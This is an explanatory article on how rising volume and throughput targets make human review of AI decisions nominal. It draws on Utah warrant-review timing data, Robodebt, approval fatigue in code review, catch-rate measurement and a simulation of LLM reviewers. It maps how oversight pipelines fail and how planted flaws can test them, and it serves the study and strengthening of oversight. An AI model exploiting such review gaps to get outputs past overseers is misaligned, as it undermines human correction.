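# How Cost and Throughput Pressure Erodes Human Review of AI Decisions

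## What a human review step is, and when it has become nominal

Human review of AI decisions means having a person check what an AI system produces, either before anyone acts on it or soon enough afterwards to undo the result. Hospitals, welfare offices, police forces and software companies all rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. The idea is older than AI; courts have long required a judge to approve certain police searches beforehand. Both kinds of review take time, and reviewers have a limited amount of it.

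At the start of 2018 a police officer in Utah asked a judge for a warrant to enter a property at night without knocking. The affidavit, the officer's sworn statement of the grounds for the search, ran to nearly 2,700 words. The judge opened, reviewed and approved it in 46 seconds, as de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, found from the state's electronic records. That is about 3,500 words a minute, more than ten times the speed at which most adults read. (The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies.)

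An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to read a one-line change to a running service. It looked like the kind of routine change that normally gets a quick approval, but it would have broken the service's login check. An AI review tool flagged the line before it went live, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. The story comes from *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced that tool as a product, and Anthropic did not say whether a person or a model wrote the line. But a team at Google Cloud described its own developers reflexively clicking "Approve" when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, sent them a constant stream of small changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use the common name for this, approval fatigue, in which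 attention declines after many requests, most of them harmless.

An approval looks the same on file whether or not anyone read the document.

### Steps, pipelines and capacity

A review step is a point in a process where a person must examine an output before it takes effect or becomes final. Organisations usually combine several such steps with automated checks, and the whole sequence is the AI system's oversight pipeline. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits the human part of a pipeline into layers. In its hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches many cases for signs that the tool is getting worse, and a compliance officer can order retraining based on patient reports. The radiologist's check can be nominal while the designer's works well, so it makes sense to assess each step separately.

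The timing of a review limits what it can do. Review before an action can prevent the harm, but everything has to wait for the reviewer. Review after an action lets work proceed, but depends on someone being able to reverse the action. An office can pay a wrongly refused benefit late, but nobody can undo the search of a house. Review of a sample leaves some decisions unchecked. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, mentions a sampling rate of 10% as an example in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). At that rate, nine in ten decisions take effect without human review, and reviewers have to infer how sound those are from the tenth they check.

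*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, recommends dropping review of a kind of task only after about 3/*q* clean audits of that kind of task, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If a system errs at rate *q*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen outputs are all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*. An organisation that can accept 1% errors therefore needs about 300 clean audits in a row.

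Throughput is the number of items a process completes in a given time, and review capacity is the number that the available reviewers can examine properly in that time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are costly, uses three quantities: *V*, the number of outputs that need review; *L*, the reviewer time each one takes at the required depth; and *C*, the reviewer time available. Real review of everything is possible only if *VL* ≤ *C*. A reviewer who has 480 minutes in the day and needs ten minutes per item can handle 48 items. If the same reviewer receives 200 items, each gets only 2.4 minutes. Either the reviewer skims or a queue builds up. If a queue builds up, much depends on the default on missing review, meaning whether an item that nobody reaches in time goes ahead or stops.

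A review step can become nominal without the organisation noticing. Suppose 5% of an organisation's 1,000 monthly outputs are wrong and its reviewers stop 80% of those. They catch 40 errors and miss 10. Then volume doubles, and the reviewers hurry and stop only 40% of the 100 wrong outputs. They still catch 40 errors, so the monthly error figures look unchanged, but they now miss 60. These numbers are invented, but *Flow-by-Flow* describes the same mechanism, in which institutions observe and respond to only the errors that reviewers detect.

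A review is nominal when an organisation records it as done but it has little or no chance of changing the outcome. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, oversight becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. But review can be just as nominal when the reviewer has plenty of time, if something else it needs is missing.

### What a working review needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that this requires a person to have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to see when to use it, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. In practice, someone working through a queue needs time, information, competence, authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

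The EDPS checklist includes questions about whether operators have enough time, such as whether they have a maximum workload for each shift and are free of other tasks while they review. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that an approval queue is the wrong design where a decision has to come faster than a competent person could reach it. Ghanem also wants reviewers to see the evidence, its origin and the machine's uncertainty when they decide. Reviewers should be competent to do the task unaided, and the organisation should test this from time to time.

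Reviewers can have formal authority to overrule a system but be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the right to overrule it, but the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they had excessive workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. When a manager prohibits overrides, the adviser's right to make them is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that is not connected to anything.

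Reviewers who refuse to approve a decision are more often penalised through a worse performance score than through formal punishment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the condition that overriding "carries no career cost under a throughput metric". Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example of what happens when that condition is not met. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued, and the EDPS reports that many employees processed them without proper review.

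Paperwork can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt that they could justify the change. *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide from the Council on Criminal Justice, a non-partisan American policy organisation, recommends that agencies document every override along with the operator's reasons, which could have this effect. The records are useful, but a tired reviewer will lean towards approving if that takes one click and overriding takes a written paragraph. An agency that wants the records might do better to ask for a short reason for either decision.

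### Four measures of review

Organisations that try to check their reviewers usually look at time per item, approval rate, override rate or catch rate.

Nobody reads 2,700 words carefully in 46 seconds, so a very short time per item can show that a review was inadequate. But a logged hour doesn't prove that the review was careful, because the file may simply have been open on a screen.

The approval rate is harder to read than it looks. Utah's judges eventually approved 98% of the warrant applications they ruled on, counting those that officers revised and sent back. De Figueiredo and colleagues offer two explanations: officers almost never submit an application that falls short of the legal standard, or judges working at such speed miss some that do. They think both play a part. They also reject the idea of a pure rubber stamp, since judges do turn some applications down. What they lack,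 as they acknowledge, is a measure of how many applications deserved refusal, and without it a 98% approval rate is compatible with almost anything. Take a simplified case in which reviewers reject 2 items in every 100:

| Wrong items per 100 | Items rejected per 100 | Highest possible catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 20 | 2 | 10% |

These are ceilings, because some of the rejected items may have been fine.

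The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject, whether or not the outputs were wrong. It is nearly the complement of the approval rate and shares its weakness, but it becomes useful when compared with an independent estimate of the machine's error rate. Ghanem infers that an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing. Some overrides don't prove that review is happening, however, because a reviewer who rejects a random 5% of items from a machine that gets 5% wrong has an override rate equal to the error rate but catches only one error in twenty. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high override rate does not guarantee effective review either, and the EDPS treats a constant need for intervention as a sign that the system should not be in use at all.

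The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs sent to a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects. It is the only direct measure of whether review achieves its purpose, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways to find out. An organisation can plant known errors in the work stream and see whether reviewers notice them. Or it can have people judge past cases with ample time and resources, then compare their verdicts with what reviewers catch under an ordinary load. Either way, the result applies only to the kinds of error tested. A reviewer who spots planted typing mistakes may still miss a false premise.

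Reviewers can only catch flaws that reach them, so a high catch rate at the review step is weak evidence of how well the whole pipeline works. If automated monitors send 60% of flaws to human reviewers, who stop 80% of those, the pipeline stops 48% of flaws. For this reason, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws at the start of the pipeline and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

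### Removed, hollowed out or replaced

Complaints that human review is disappearing run together three different changes.

An organisation may remove a review openly. Ghanem defends this for actions that are easy to reverse and already covered by an independent check, especially where there are so many actions that reviewers would otherwise rubber-stamp them. He hypothesises, for others to test, that under those conditions auditing a sample of a tightly limited system's actions will catch more errors than asking a person to approve each one. Even if removing the review is a mistake, everyone can see that it is gone and plan accordingly.

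When a review step stays in place but stops working, as happened under Robodebt, people continue to rely on it. The person who receives the debt notice, the manager who reads the compliance report and the colleague at the next checkpoint all have reason to think that somebody checked the decision. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) calls the result "procedural theater".

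A machine may also take over the review while a person keeps signing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *New trend*, from a publication about the software industry, passes on anecdotal accounts of developers who simply approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. Whether anything is lost then depends on how good the AI reviewer is and on whether it overlooks the same things as the AI that wrote the code. Ghanem gives the calculation. Let *b* be the chance that the writer introduces a flaw in a given task, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the probability that a flaw escapes is

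E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

If the writer and the reviewer each fail on an average of 10% of tasks and their failures are independent, the covariance is zero and 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. If the reviewer tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the writer makes them, the covariance is positive and the rate is higher. This is likely when both are models trained on much the same data. It is also likely when a person reads the machine's verdict before forming a view, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Ghanem would therefore have reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

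### Criminal justice as a comparison

Criminal justice offers useful evidence on human review because its review steps are formal. The law specifies who must approve a search and who is entitled to a defence lawyer, and these safeguards have operated for decades with too little money and too few staff. They also leave public records. Utah's system, for example, logs when a judge opens a warrant application and when the judge signs it. Few companies publish anything comparable about their reviewers. Even with such records available, de Figueiredo and colleagues could find only four empirical studies of warrant application and review from the previous 45 years.

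The comparison is weakest on growth. An officer has to investigate something before asking for a warrant, and police and prosecutors cannot multiply their output without hiring, as AI systems can. *Agentic Code Review*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, explains that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer happened to be able to read code faster than a junior one could write it. Anthropic says that its code output per engineer tripled in a year. Training, tools and hiring raise review capacity, but *Flow-by-Flow* argues that they cannot raise it as fast as AI-assisted output can grow. Court records can show what people do under a heavy and fairly steady load, but they are a poor guide to what people do when the load triples.

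The institutions differ too. A judge does not work for the police, whereas an engineer who reviews a colleague's code usually shares the colleague's employer and deadline, so the pressure to approve may well be stronger inside a company than the court evidence suggests. But companies can test code before release and often reverse a bad change. A company that runs its own AI agents can also limit their output to what its reviewers can read, while a court has to take the applications that police bring.

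## How rising volume turns checking into approving

Growing volume can weaken review in several ways, and each calls for a different remedy. More staff will help reviewers who have no time, but not reviewers who have forgotten how to do the task themselves. All of these problems leave a record of many approvals and few refusals, so an organisation needs more specific evidence to tell which one it has.

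### Too little time per item

In a hypothetical office, an AI system decides 400 benefit claims a day and gets 5% of them, or 20, wrong. A proper review takes 6 minutes, so reviewing every claim would take 2,400 minutes. One reviewer has 420 minutes a day, so the office needs 5.7 reviewers, but it has only one. That person can skim all 400 files at 63 seconds each, or review 70 properly and leave the other 330 unreviewed.

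Suppose a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a file has a 1 − e^(−*t*/3) chance of catching an error in it. That gives 28% after one minute, 49% after two and 86% after six, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. Suppose also that the office's risk score can pick out 70 files containing half the day's errors. In a second version of the example, the reviewer spends the first 45 seconds on each file opening it and finding the right documents, so *t* in the formula becomes *t* − 0.75.

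| How the reviewer spends 420 minutes | Errors caught if reading starts at once | Errors caught if the first 45 seconds are lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skims all 400 files | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Reviews a random 70 properly | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Reviews the 70 riskiest properly | 8.6 | 8.3 |

Skimming beats random sampling in the first version because the first minute on a new file finds more errors than the sixth minute on an old one. In the second version, the skimmer loses 45 seconds on each of 400 files, or 300 of the 420 minutes, which leaves 18 seconds of reading per file. The sampler, at six minutes per file, loses only 52.5 minutes. (The sampler would catch the most errors, 3.7, by opening about 158 files for about 2.7 minutes each, including the 45 seconds lost.) An office choosing between skimming and sampling should therefore find out how long its reviewers take to understand a new case well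 enough to start checking it. It should also consider that a skimmer can report 400 completed reviews on a day after missing 18 of the 20 errors.

Targeting beats skimming in both versions, but only because the example assumes a good risk score. If reading starts at once, targeting is better only if the 70 flagged files contain about seven or more of the 20 errors, twice the number expected by chance. A risk score from the model that made the decisions may well be lowest where that model is confidently wrong.

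*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a targeted review of decisions about American food benefits. After a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a language model reads the file and flags possible errors. Human reviewers then work through the flags, starting with the category of error that has cost their state the most. The simulation assumes that the model cannot detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed, because nothing in the file would indicate it. Reviewers would not find those cases by spending more time on the flags.

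Public offices faced this shortage of time long before AI. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, social workers and lower-court judges, who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion. He cites an observer who found that one criminal court handled 72% of its cases in a minute or less. Lipsky thought that most such workers remain reasonably dedicated, but that they develop routines to get through the load and then come to see the result as the best anyone could do in the circumstances. One of the routines he lists is "rubber-stamping", meaning accepting someone else's judgement to avoid making an independent one. A reviewer who approves an AI system's decision without reading it is doing the same.

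An office could test whether lack of time makes reviewers miss errors by giving the same reviewers a similar mix of files and varying the time allowed for each. If it does, the share of errors they catch should fall when they have less time and recover when the time is restored. Research on patent examiners, which *Flow-by-Flow* cites, comes close to this test because examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests random audits to find officials who approve decisions faster than they could physically check them. Fast approvals alone are weaker evidence that lack of time is the cause, because an official with an almost empty queue can also click through it in seconds.

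### When the load keeps growing

One overloaded week does little lasting harm if the backlog clears, but load that stays above capacity is a more serious concern. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) argues that oversight becomes nominal when a person remains liable for errors, human capacity is limited, and economic pressure pushes AI output past that limit. Naito's later paper, *Flow-by-Flow*, works out how long extra capacity can delay this.

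If the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity grows by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If capacity stays constant at *s* times the initial load, and the load grows at an annual rate *g*, the two meet after ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% growth, an office with twice the capacity it needs has none to spare after 2.6 years. Doubling its reviewers gives it another 2.6 years, and then it has to double them again. Reviewers can keep up indefinitely only if their capacity grows by at least the same percentage as the load.

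The mathematics is elementary, as Naito acknowledges, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing ties volume to what reviewers can check. This assumption is realistic for patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone may submit. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The assumption is less realistic for a hospital whose own staff review AI diagnoses, because the number of patients limits the work, and *Flow-by-Flow* leaves such cases out. The invented benefits office may also fall outside the argument if its managers decide how many claims the AI system handles, because they would then be choosing the overload.

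Lipsky gives a different reason to doubt that hiring will help. Demand for public services, he argues, tends to rise to meet the supply, just as new lanes on the Long Island Expressway attracted more drivers until traffic was as bad as before. He says that adding judges does not necessarily shorten court delays either, because a court with more judges may tolerate more delaying tactics from lawyers. The benefits office might likewise hire a second reviewer and then let the AI system decide 800 claims. But people do not seek out review as they seek medical care, so the parallel holds only where managers use spare reviewer time to increase output.

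More accurate AI would not necessarily solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which AI triples the number of applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. They could fall with other numbers, but the example shows why an organisation needs to track the number of errors that get through as well as the error rate.

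### Errors that become rare

Reviewers also find fewer errors as the AI system becomes more accurate. In the invented office, someone who properly reviews a random 70 files catches about three errors a day. If the system's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the same reviewer finds about one error every three days and reads more than 200 files between finds. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research in which people searching for rare targets missed a disproportionate share of them. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. The look of the output may also weaken review. According to *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, reviewers scrutinize AI output less because it looks polished.

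The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel describes the general pattern as an efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. In a passage from his book that appears in AeroSafety World's *InfoScan* (2009), he says that people under high demands for productivity reduce thoroughness until they meet their productivity goals, and that high demands for safety have the reverse effect. Hollnagel's lecture slides, *The ETTO Principle* (2013), list rules of thumb people use to save effort, including "Normally OK, no need to check" and "Will be checked by someone else". He also retells a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents, in which a circular-saw operator lost a thumb after pushing a board past the blade by hand, against instructions. The operator had made similar cuts about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 in all, without injury, and each one had made the shortcut look safer.

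Hollnagel thinks such shortcuts are normal, necessary and usually successful, and he does not regard them as misconduct. Air traffic controllers on the Frankfurt approach save about 1.7 seconds per transmission by departing from standard phrasing. At more than 700 transmissions an hour, saving even one second each time frees about 11 minutes. Approving most files unread may likewise be reasonable if errors are rare, minor and easy to reverse. His principle explains why people skip checks but gives little help in deciding beforehand which ones they can safely skip. He makes the related complaint that people are told they should have been thorough only after efficiency turns out to have been the wrong choice.

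If reviewers miss errors because errors are rare, they should catch a smaller share of planted errors when those are less frequent, even with the same time per file. Giving them more time would then do little good.

### Refusals that cost more than approvals

Sterz and colleagues worry that reviewers will let a doubtful output stand to avoid writing an override report. This concern becomes more serious as volume rises. Suppose that a refusal takes five minutes to write up and an approval takes one click. A reviewer with few files can write the report without taking time from the others, but a reviewer who has 63 seconds per file gives up the time for nearly five other files with every refusal.

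The effect should be strongest in doubtful cases, since a reviewer will probably still refuse a claim that is plainly wrong. An office could test this by changing only the form, so that approving and refusing take equal effort. Refusals should then rise, mainly in doubtful cases. Someone would also have to recheck the extra refusals to see how many were right.

One remedy is to make approval harder. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a paper on how administrative systems can leave people with authority in name only, proposes that software for high-risk cases require reviewers to request more evidence, inspect its source or write down their reasons before approving. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* also calls for reasons for approval, but only in the highest-stakes decisions. That limit is practical because if the reviewer in the invented office spent one minute justifying each of 400 approvals,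 this would take 400 of the 420 minutes in the day. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that such pauses are unlikely to appear reliably under competitive pressure, and proposes requiring them through public procurement standards and regulation.

### Targets that count finished work

*Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) describes lower-court judges under constant pressure from their judicial superiors to reduce the backlog. The need to keep cases moving conflicts with the ideal of hearing each one on its merits, and judges set bail and sentences without knowing the defendant's background. A court administrator can count the cases a judge closes much more easily than the cases the judge got wrong.

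The same gap in AI review can mislead managers, who see only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the invented office, where opening a file takes 45 seconds, switches from targeted review to skimming to meet a new target for completed files. The errors it records fall from 8.3 a day to 1.9. A manager looking only at that figure could conclude that the AI system now needs less review and give it more work.

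Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained how practice can deteriorate like this without anyone deciding that it should. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argues that rules never settle every detail of a job, so people keep trying small variations. They notice which ones take less effort, and management usually lets them know which ones cost less. Both pressures gradually move the work towards the boundary of safe performance.

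Several layers of protection can make this drift harder to notice, because when one layer lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends on shortcuts that other people have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping business had made separate decisions about loads, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Similarly, in an oversight pipeline, a developer might approve code quickly because an automated check runs next, while the team that maintains the check loosens it because they assume a developer reads everything.

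Rasmussen drew on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Such reports don't cover organisations that faced the same pressures and had no accident, which fits Hollnagel's remark that investigators rarely study successful work. The cases therefore suggest that drift can create the conditions for an accident, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

An office could test the effect of its targets by scoring some reviewers on completed files and others on planted errors caught, with equal time per file. If the targets weaken review, those scored on completed files should catch fewer errors. Drift should also lower the catch rate over months, even while the workload and the types of error stay the same. Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to work only while they kept up the pressure, and thought people would use up any wider safety margin. He preferred to show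 people where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it. An office could do this by regularly telling reviewers which errors they had missed.

### Loss of the skill needed to check

Organisations adopt AI partly to relieve their most skilled people, but *HAIF* points out that checking AI output takes the same skills. High volume can erode those skills, because a reviewer who spends every day approving files no longer decides cases from scratch, and a newcomer who starts as a reviewer may never have learned to. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that regulation can guarantee that a person can intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should.

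In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito proposes how checking could turn into approving even when reviewers pay attention. An operator watching a machine can compare its temperature with a known normal range, but someone checking a written argument has to rely largely on their own sense of what sound work looks like. Naito argues that constant exposure to AI text shifts that sense towards whatever the AI system usually produces. If so, reviewers may become better at choosing among the options the system presents and worse at noticing a hazard that none of the options mentions.

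Naito presents this as a conditional argument and did not follow reviewers over time. Experience could also improve reviewers' judgement, since someone who reads thousands of outputs from one system may learn its recurring mistakes. To find out, an organisation could give its reviewers test cases with ample time and no AI advice, and compare their scores over several years with those of colleagues who still do the work themselves. If the reviewers' scores fall relative to their colleagues', a lighter workload will not restore them without practice or retraining.

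### Advice before judgement in a simulated welfare office

Several of these mechanisms are likely to operate together in a real office. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes people and AI systems adapting to each other under organisational pressure until reviewers merely confirm the AI's output. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* proposes a more specific version, the "optimisation trap", in which early advice, compressed information and heavy workload make the review less thorough while the reviewer keeps full formal authority.

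The paper tests the idea in a simulation of welfare-eligibility decisions. Four open-source language models judge the cases as reviewers, and a separate mathematical layer tracks how the reviewers' attention is divided and how their trust in the algorithm changes. The simulation ran 12 times and produced 16,070 decisions over 120 agent-days, or about 134 decisions per simulated reviewer per day.

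The reviewers corrected fewer of the algorithm's errors in routine cases when they saw its recommendation before forming a provisional assessment. The drop was between 16.7 and 43.1 percentage points, and it appeared with all four models. Making the algorithm more accurate on routine cases also made the reviewers depend on it more in unusual ones, but only when they saw its recommendation first. If people behave the same way, an office could avoid some of the harm from rare errors by changing what reviewers see first on the screen. Shifts in attention did not reliably improve accuracy for applicants with gaps in their documents or income from gig work.

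The reviewers in this study are language models, which do not get tired or worry about a manager's targets. The researchers' own equations govern attention and trust, so the simulation cannot establish that a heavy workload affects people this way. A language model may also follow a recommendation just because it appears in the prompt. The paper describes the results as directional evidence and offers them as hypotheses to test in experiments with people and audits of real workflows.

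In one simple experiment of this kind, an office could pick half its files at random and ask reviewers to record a provisional judgement on those before they see the recommendation, as Ghanem advises. If the trap is real, reviewers should catch more errors in that half. The office would have to allow enough time, because a reviewer with 63 seconds per file can hardly form an independent view first.

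## What court, police and forensic records show about safeguards under load

Court and laboratory records show real people doing their ordinary work, unlike the simulation of a welfare office. The most detailed records come from Utah, where police file nearly all their search warrant applications electronically.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows a warrant only if there is "probable cause", roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will find evidence of a crime. The judge hears only from the police, because the person they want to search does not know about the application. The judge's review is therefore often the only independent check before the search.

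### Three minutes per warrant

To apply for a warrant in Utah, an officer fills in a template, and an on-call judge receives an alert. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained records, logged to the second, of when nearly 120 judges and magistrates opened and decided 33,465 applications. More than 3,200 officers filed these applications between March 2017 and January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and more than one in ten took a minute or less. These times include issuing the warrant if the judge approved the application.

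Judges approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. Counting withdrawals lowers the shares to 90% and 97%, as Maximo Langer notes in a review of the study for Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship. Some withdrawals may have been refusals in effect, since half of them came more than six minutes after the judge had opened the application.

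In The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*, which covered an earlier release of such data, court officials gave two reasons for the short times. They said that a judge who has already refused an application needs to check only the changes, and that officers in a large investigation may file several applications with the same facts. Judges also told the researchers that requests to test the blood of suspected drunk drivers are simple and similar to each other. These explanations are reasonable, and the study checks all of them.

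| Reviews counted | Number | Median time (min:sec) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All outcomes | 33,465 | 3:03 |
| Approvals | 29,817 | 2:50 |
| Refusals | 2,195 | 6:54 |
| Approvals, drunk-driving cases only | 6,256 | 1:58 |
| Approvals, all other cases | 23,553 | 3:11 |
| Approvals on first submission | 27,637 | 2:53 |
| Approvals with no closely similar affidavit in the data | 15,967 | 2:38 |

Drunk-driving cases go faster, but excluding them adds only 21 seconds to the median approval time, and excluding resubmissions adds three seconds. Excluding closely similar affidavits lowers the median, apparently because those affidavits tended to be longer.

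Refusals took more than twice as long as approvals. The researchers think this is because judges open an application expecting to approve it. They argue that if judges were checking for each required element, refusals should be quicker, since a judge can stop at the first one missing. But the software may explain part of the difference. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he approves a warrant by clicking a green thumbs-up. If he clicks the red thumbs-down, he can send the officer comments on what was wrong. Judges probably spend some of the extra four minutes typing, which makes refusing more work than approving. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Utah, later proposed requiring judges to explain their approvals in writing.

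### Reading speed

The median approved affidavit had 979 words. An average adult, reading non-fiction at 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to read it. Judges probably read legal documents faster, so the researchers checked each review time against reading speeds of 350 to 650 words a minute. Many reviews were too short for the judge to have read the whole affidavit even at 650. The researchers conclude that judges skimmed, or did not finish, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

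Skimming can be sensible, because affidavits contain standard wording and a passage on the officer's qualifications. The researchers used a language model to separate out the facts of each case, which had a median length of 465 words. A person reading at ordinary speed would finish that in just under two minutes. A judge who took the median time and went straight to the facts could have read them once and had almost a minute left to decide. (The model sometimes missed relevant facts, so the real figure is probably somewhat higher than 465.)

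That defence does not work for the fastest reviews. The researchers looked separately at warrants that judges approved within a minute, excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions. The median affidavit in this group had 438 words of facts, and the median review lasted 43 seconds. To read that many words in that time, a judge would have to read about 600 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people can scan a page for a particular word, and would have no time left to think about the decision.

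Review time also had almost no correlation with the length of the affidavit (0.069), so length accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in time. In UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, de Figueiredo says this suggests a "perfunctory reading". The coefficient may understate the relationship, because some applications stayed open for many hours, perhaps because the judge forgot about them, and a few such extreme values can hide a pattern in the rest of the data. When the researchers controlled for the type of warrant, the judge's background, the district and the time, an extra 600 words went with about one extra minute of review, which is only enough time to scan them.

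### Differences between judges

Judges in each Utah district take turns on call, so over time they should receive similar applications. Most judges' median review time was between two and four minutes. Twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few were close to one minute. In the district that includes Salt Lake City, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Approval rates ranged from almost 100% to less than 80%.

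If two judges receive the same mix of applications and one refuses a fifth of them while the other refuses almost none, at least one of them is making many mistakes, but the approval rates do not show which. The approval rates are also less precise than the review times. The data did not include the judge's name for refused applications, so de Figueiredo and colleagues assigned each refusal to whoever was on call, and they could work out the shifts in only six of the eight districts. Some judges had made little more than thirty decisions, so three extra refusals would change their approval rates by almost ten percentage points.

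Police officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers do this with their weaker applications, strict judges receive stronger ones, and approval rates understate how much judges differ in strictness.

Judges reviewed warrants about 13 seconds faster for each year they had spent on the bench, or about two minutes faster for ten years. Experienced judges may be better at finding the important passages, may have stopped expecting to find anything wrong, or may have the seniority to choose easier shifts. The researchers do not claim to know which explanation is right. They were more surprised that former defence lawyers approved warrants about two minutes faster than other judges, since they had expected former prosecutors to be faster.

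### What the judges approved

Speed matters less if the approved applications were sound. The researchers read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found that most seemed justified. But in one case, police found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from two people without giving facts that connected the DNA to the crime. In another, police traced child sexual abuse material to one internet subscriber, and the judge let them search everyone who lived in the house, although the affidavit had no evidence about the others. More often, the researchers found missing addresses, bad grammar and confusing descriptions that the judge seemed to have copied from the officer's application.

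They also read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One, approved in 39 seconds, authorised police to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but did not name its owner. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, and the judge's warrant repeated the mistake. The researchers think the error was probably harmless, but as written, the warrant allowed police to take any phone that fitted the description.

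These examples show that bad applications got through, but they do not give an error rate, because the researchers describe "several" weak warrants without counting them. The researchers also knew that the second group had received less than a minute of review, which could have made their reading more critical. Nobody can check the refusals in the same way. Utah's public safety department told the researchers that it deletes applications from its system 21 days after submission, and the courts keep only the approved ones.

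Utah's state court administrator pointed out that a defence lawyer can challenge a warrant later, but few do, and fewer succeed. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, in which courts excluded physical evidence in 0.69% of cases. Judge Blanch had seen two challenges to warrants in six years. If police search a person's home and find nothing, that person never gets a trial at which to challenge the search. In Proof Over Precedent's *Do Judges Actually Read Search Warrants?* (2026), a podcast interview with the researchers, de Figueiredo adds that phone and email companies can hand over a customer's data without the customer knowing.

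According to the study, judges also have no routine way to find out whether the searches they approved turned up what the police were looking for, so a judge could approve weak applications for years without seeing any sign of a problem. The judges who saw the study's findings were shocked that any review took less than a minute, although their own system had been recording the times. Blanch had estimated that he usually needed five to ten minutes.

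### The judiciary's objections

The Utah judiciary disputes the findings. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says it told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and they chose not to correct them. It also says judges spend about 12 minutes on each warrant on average.

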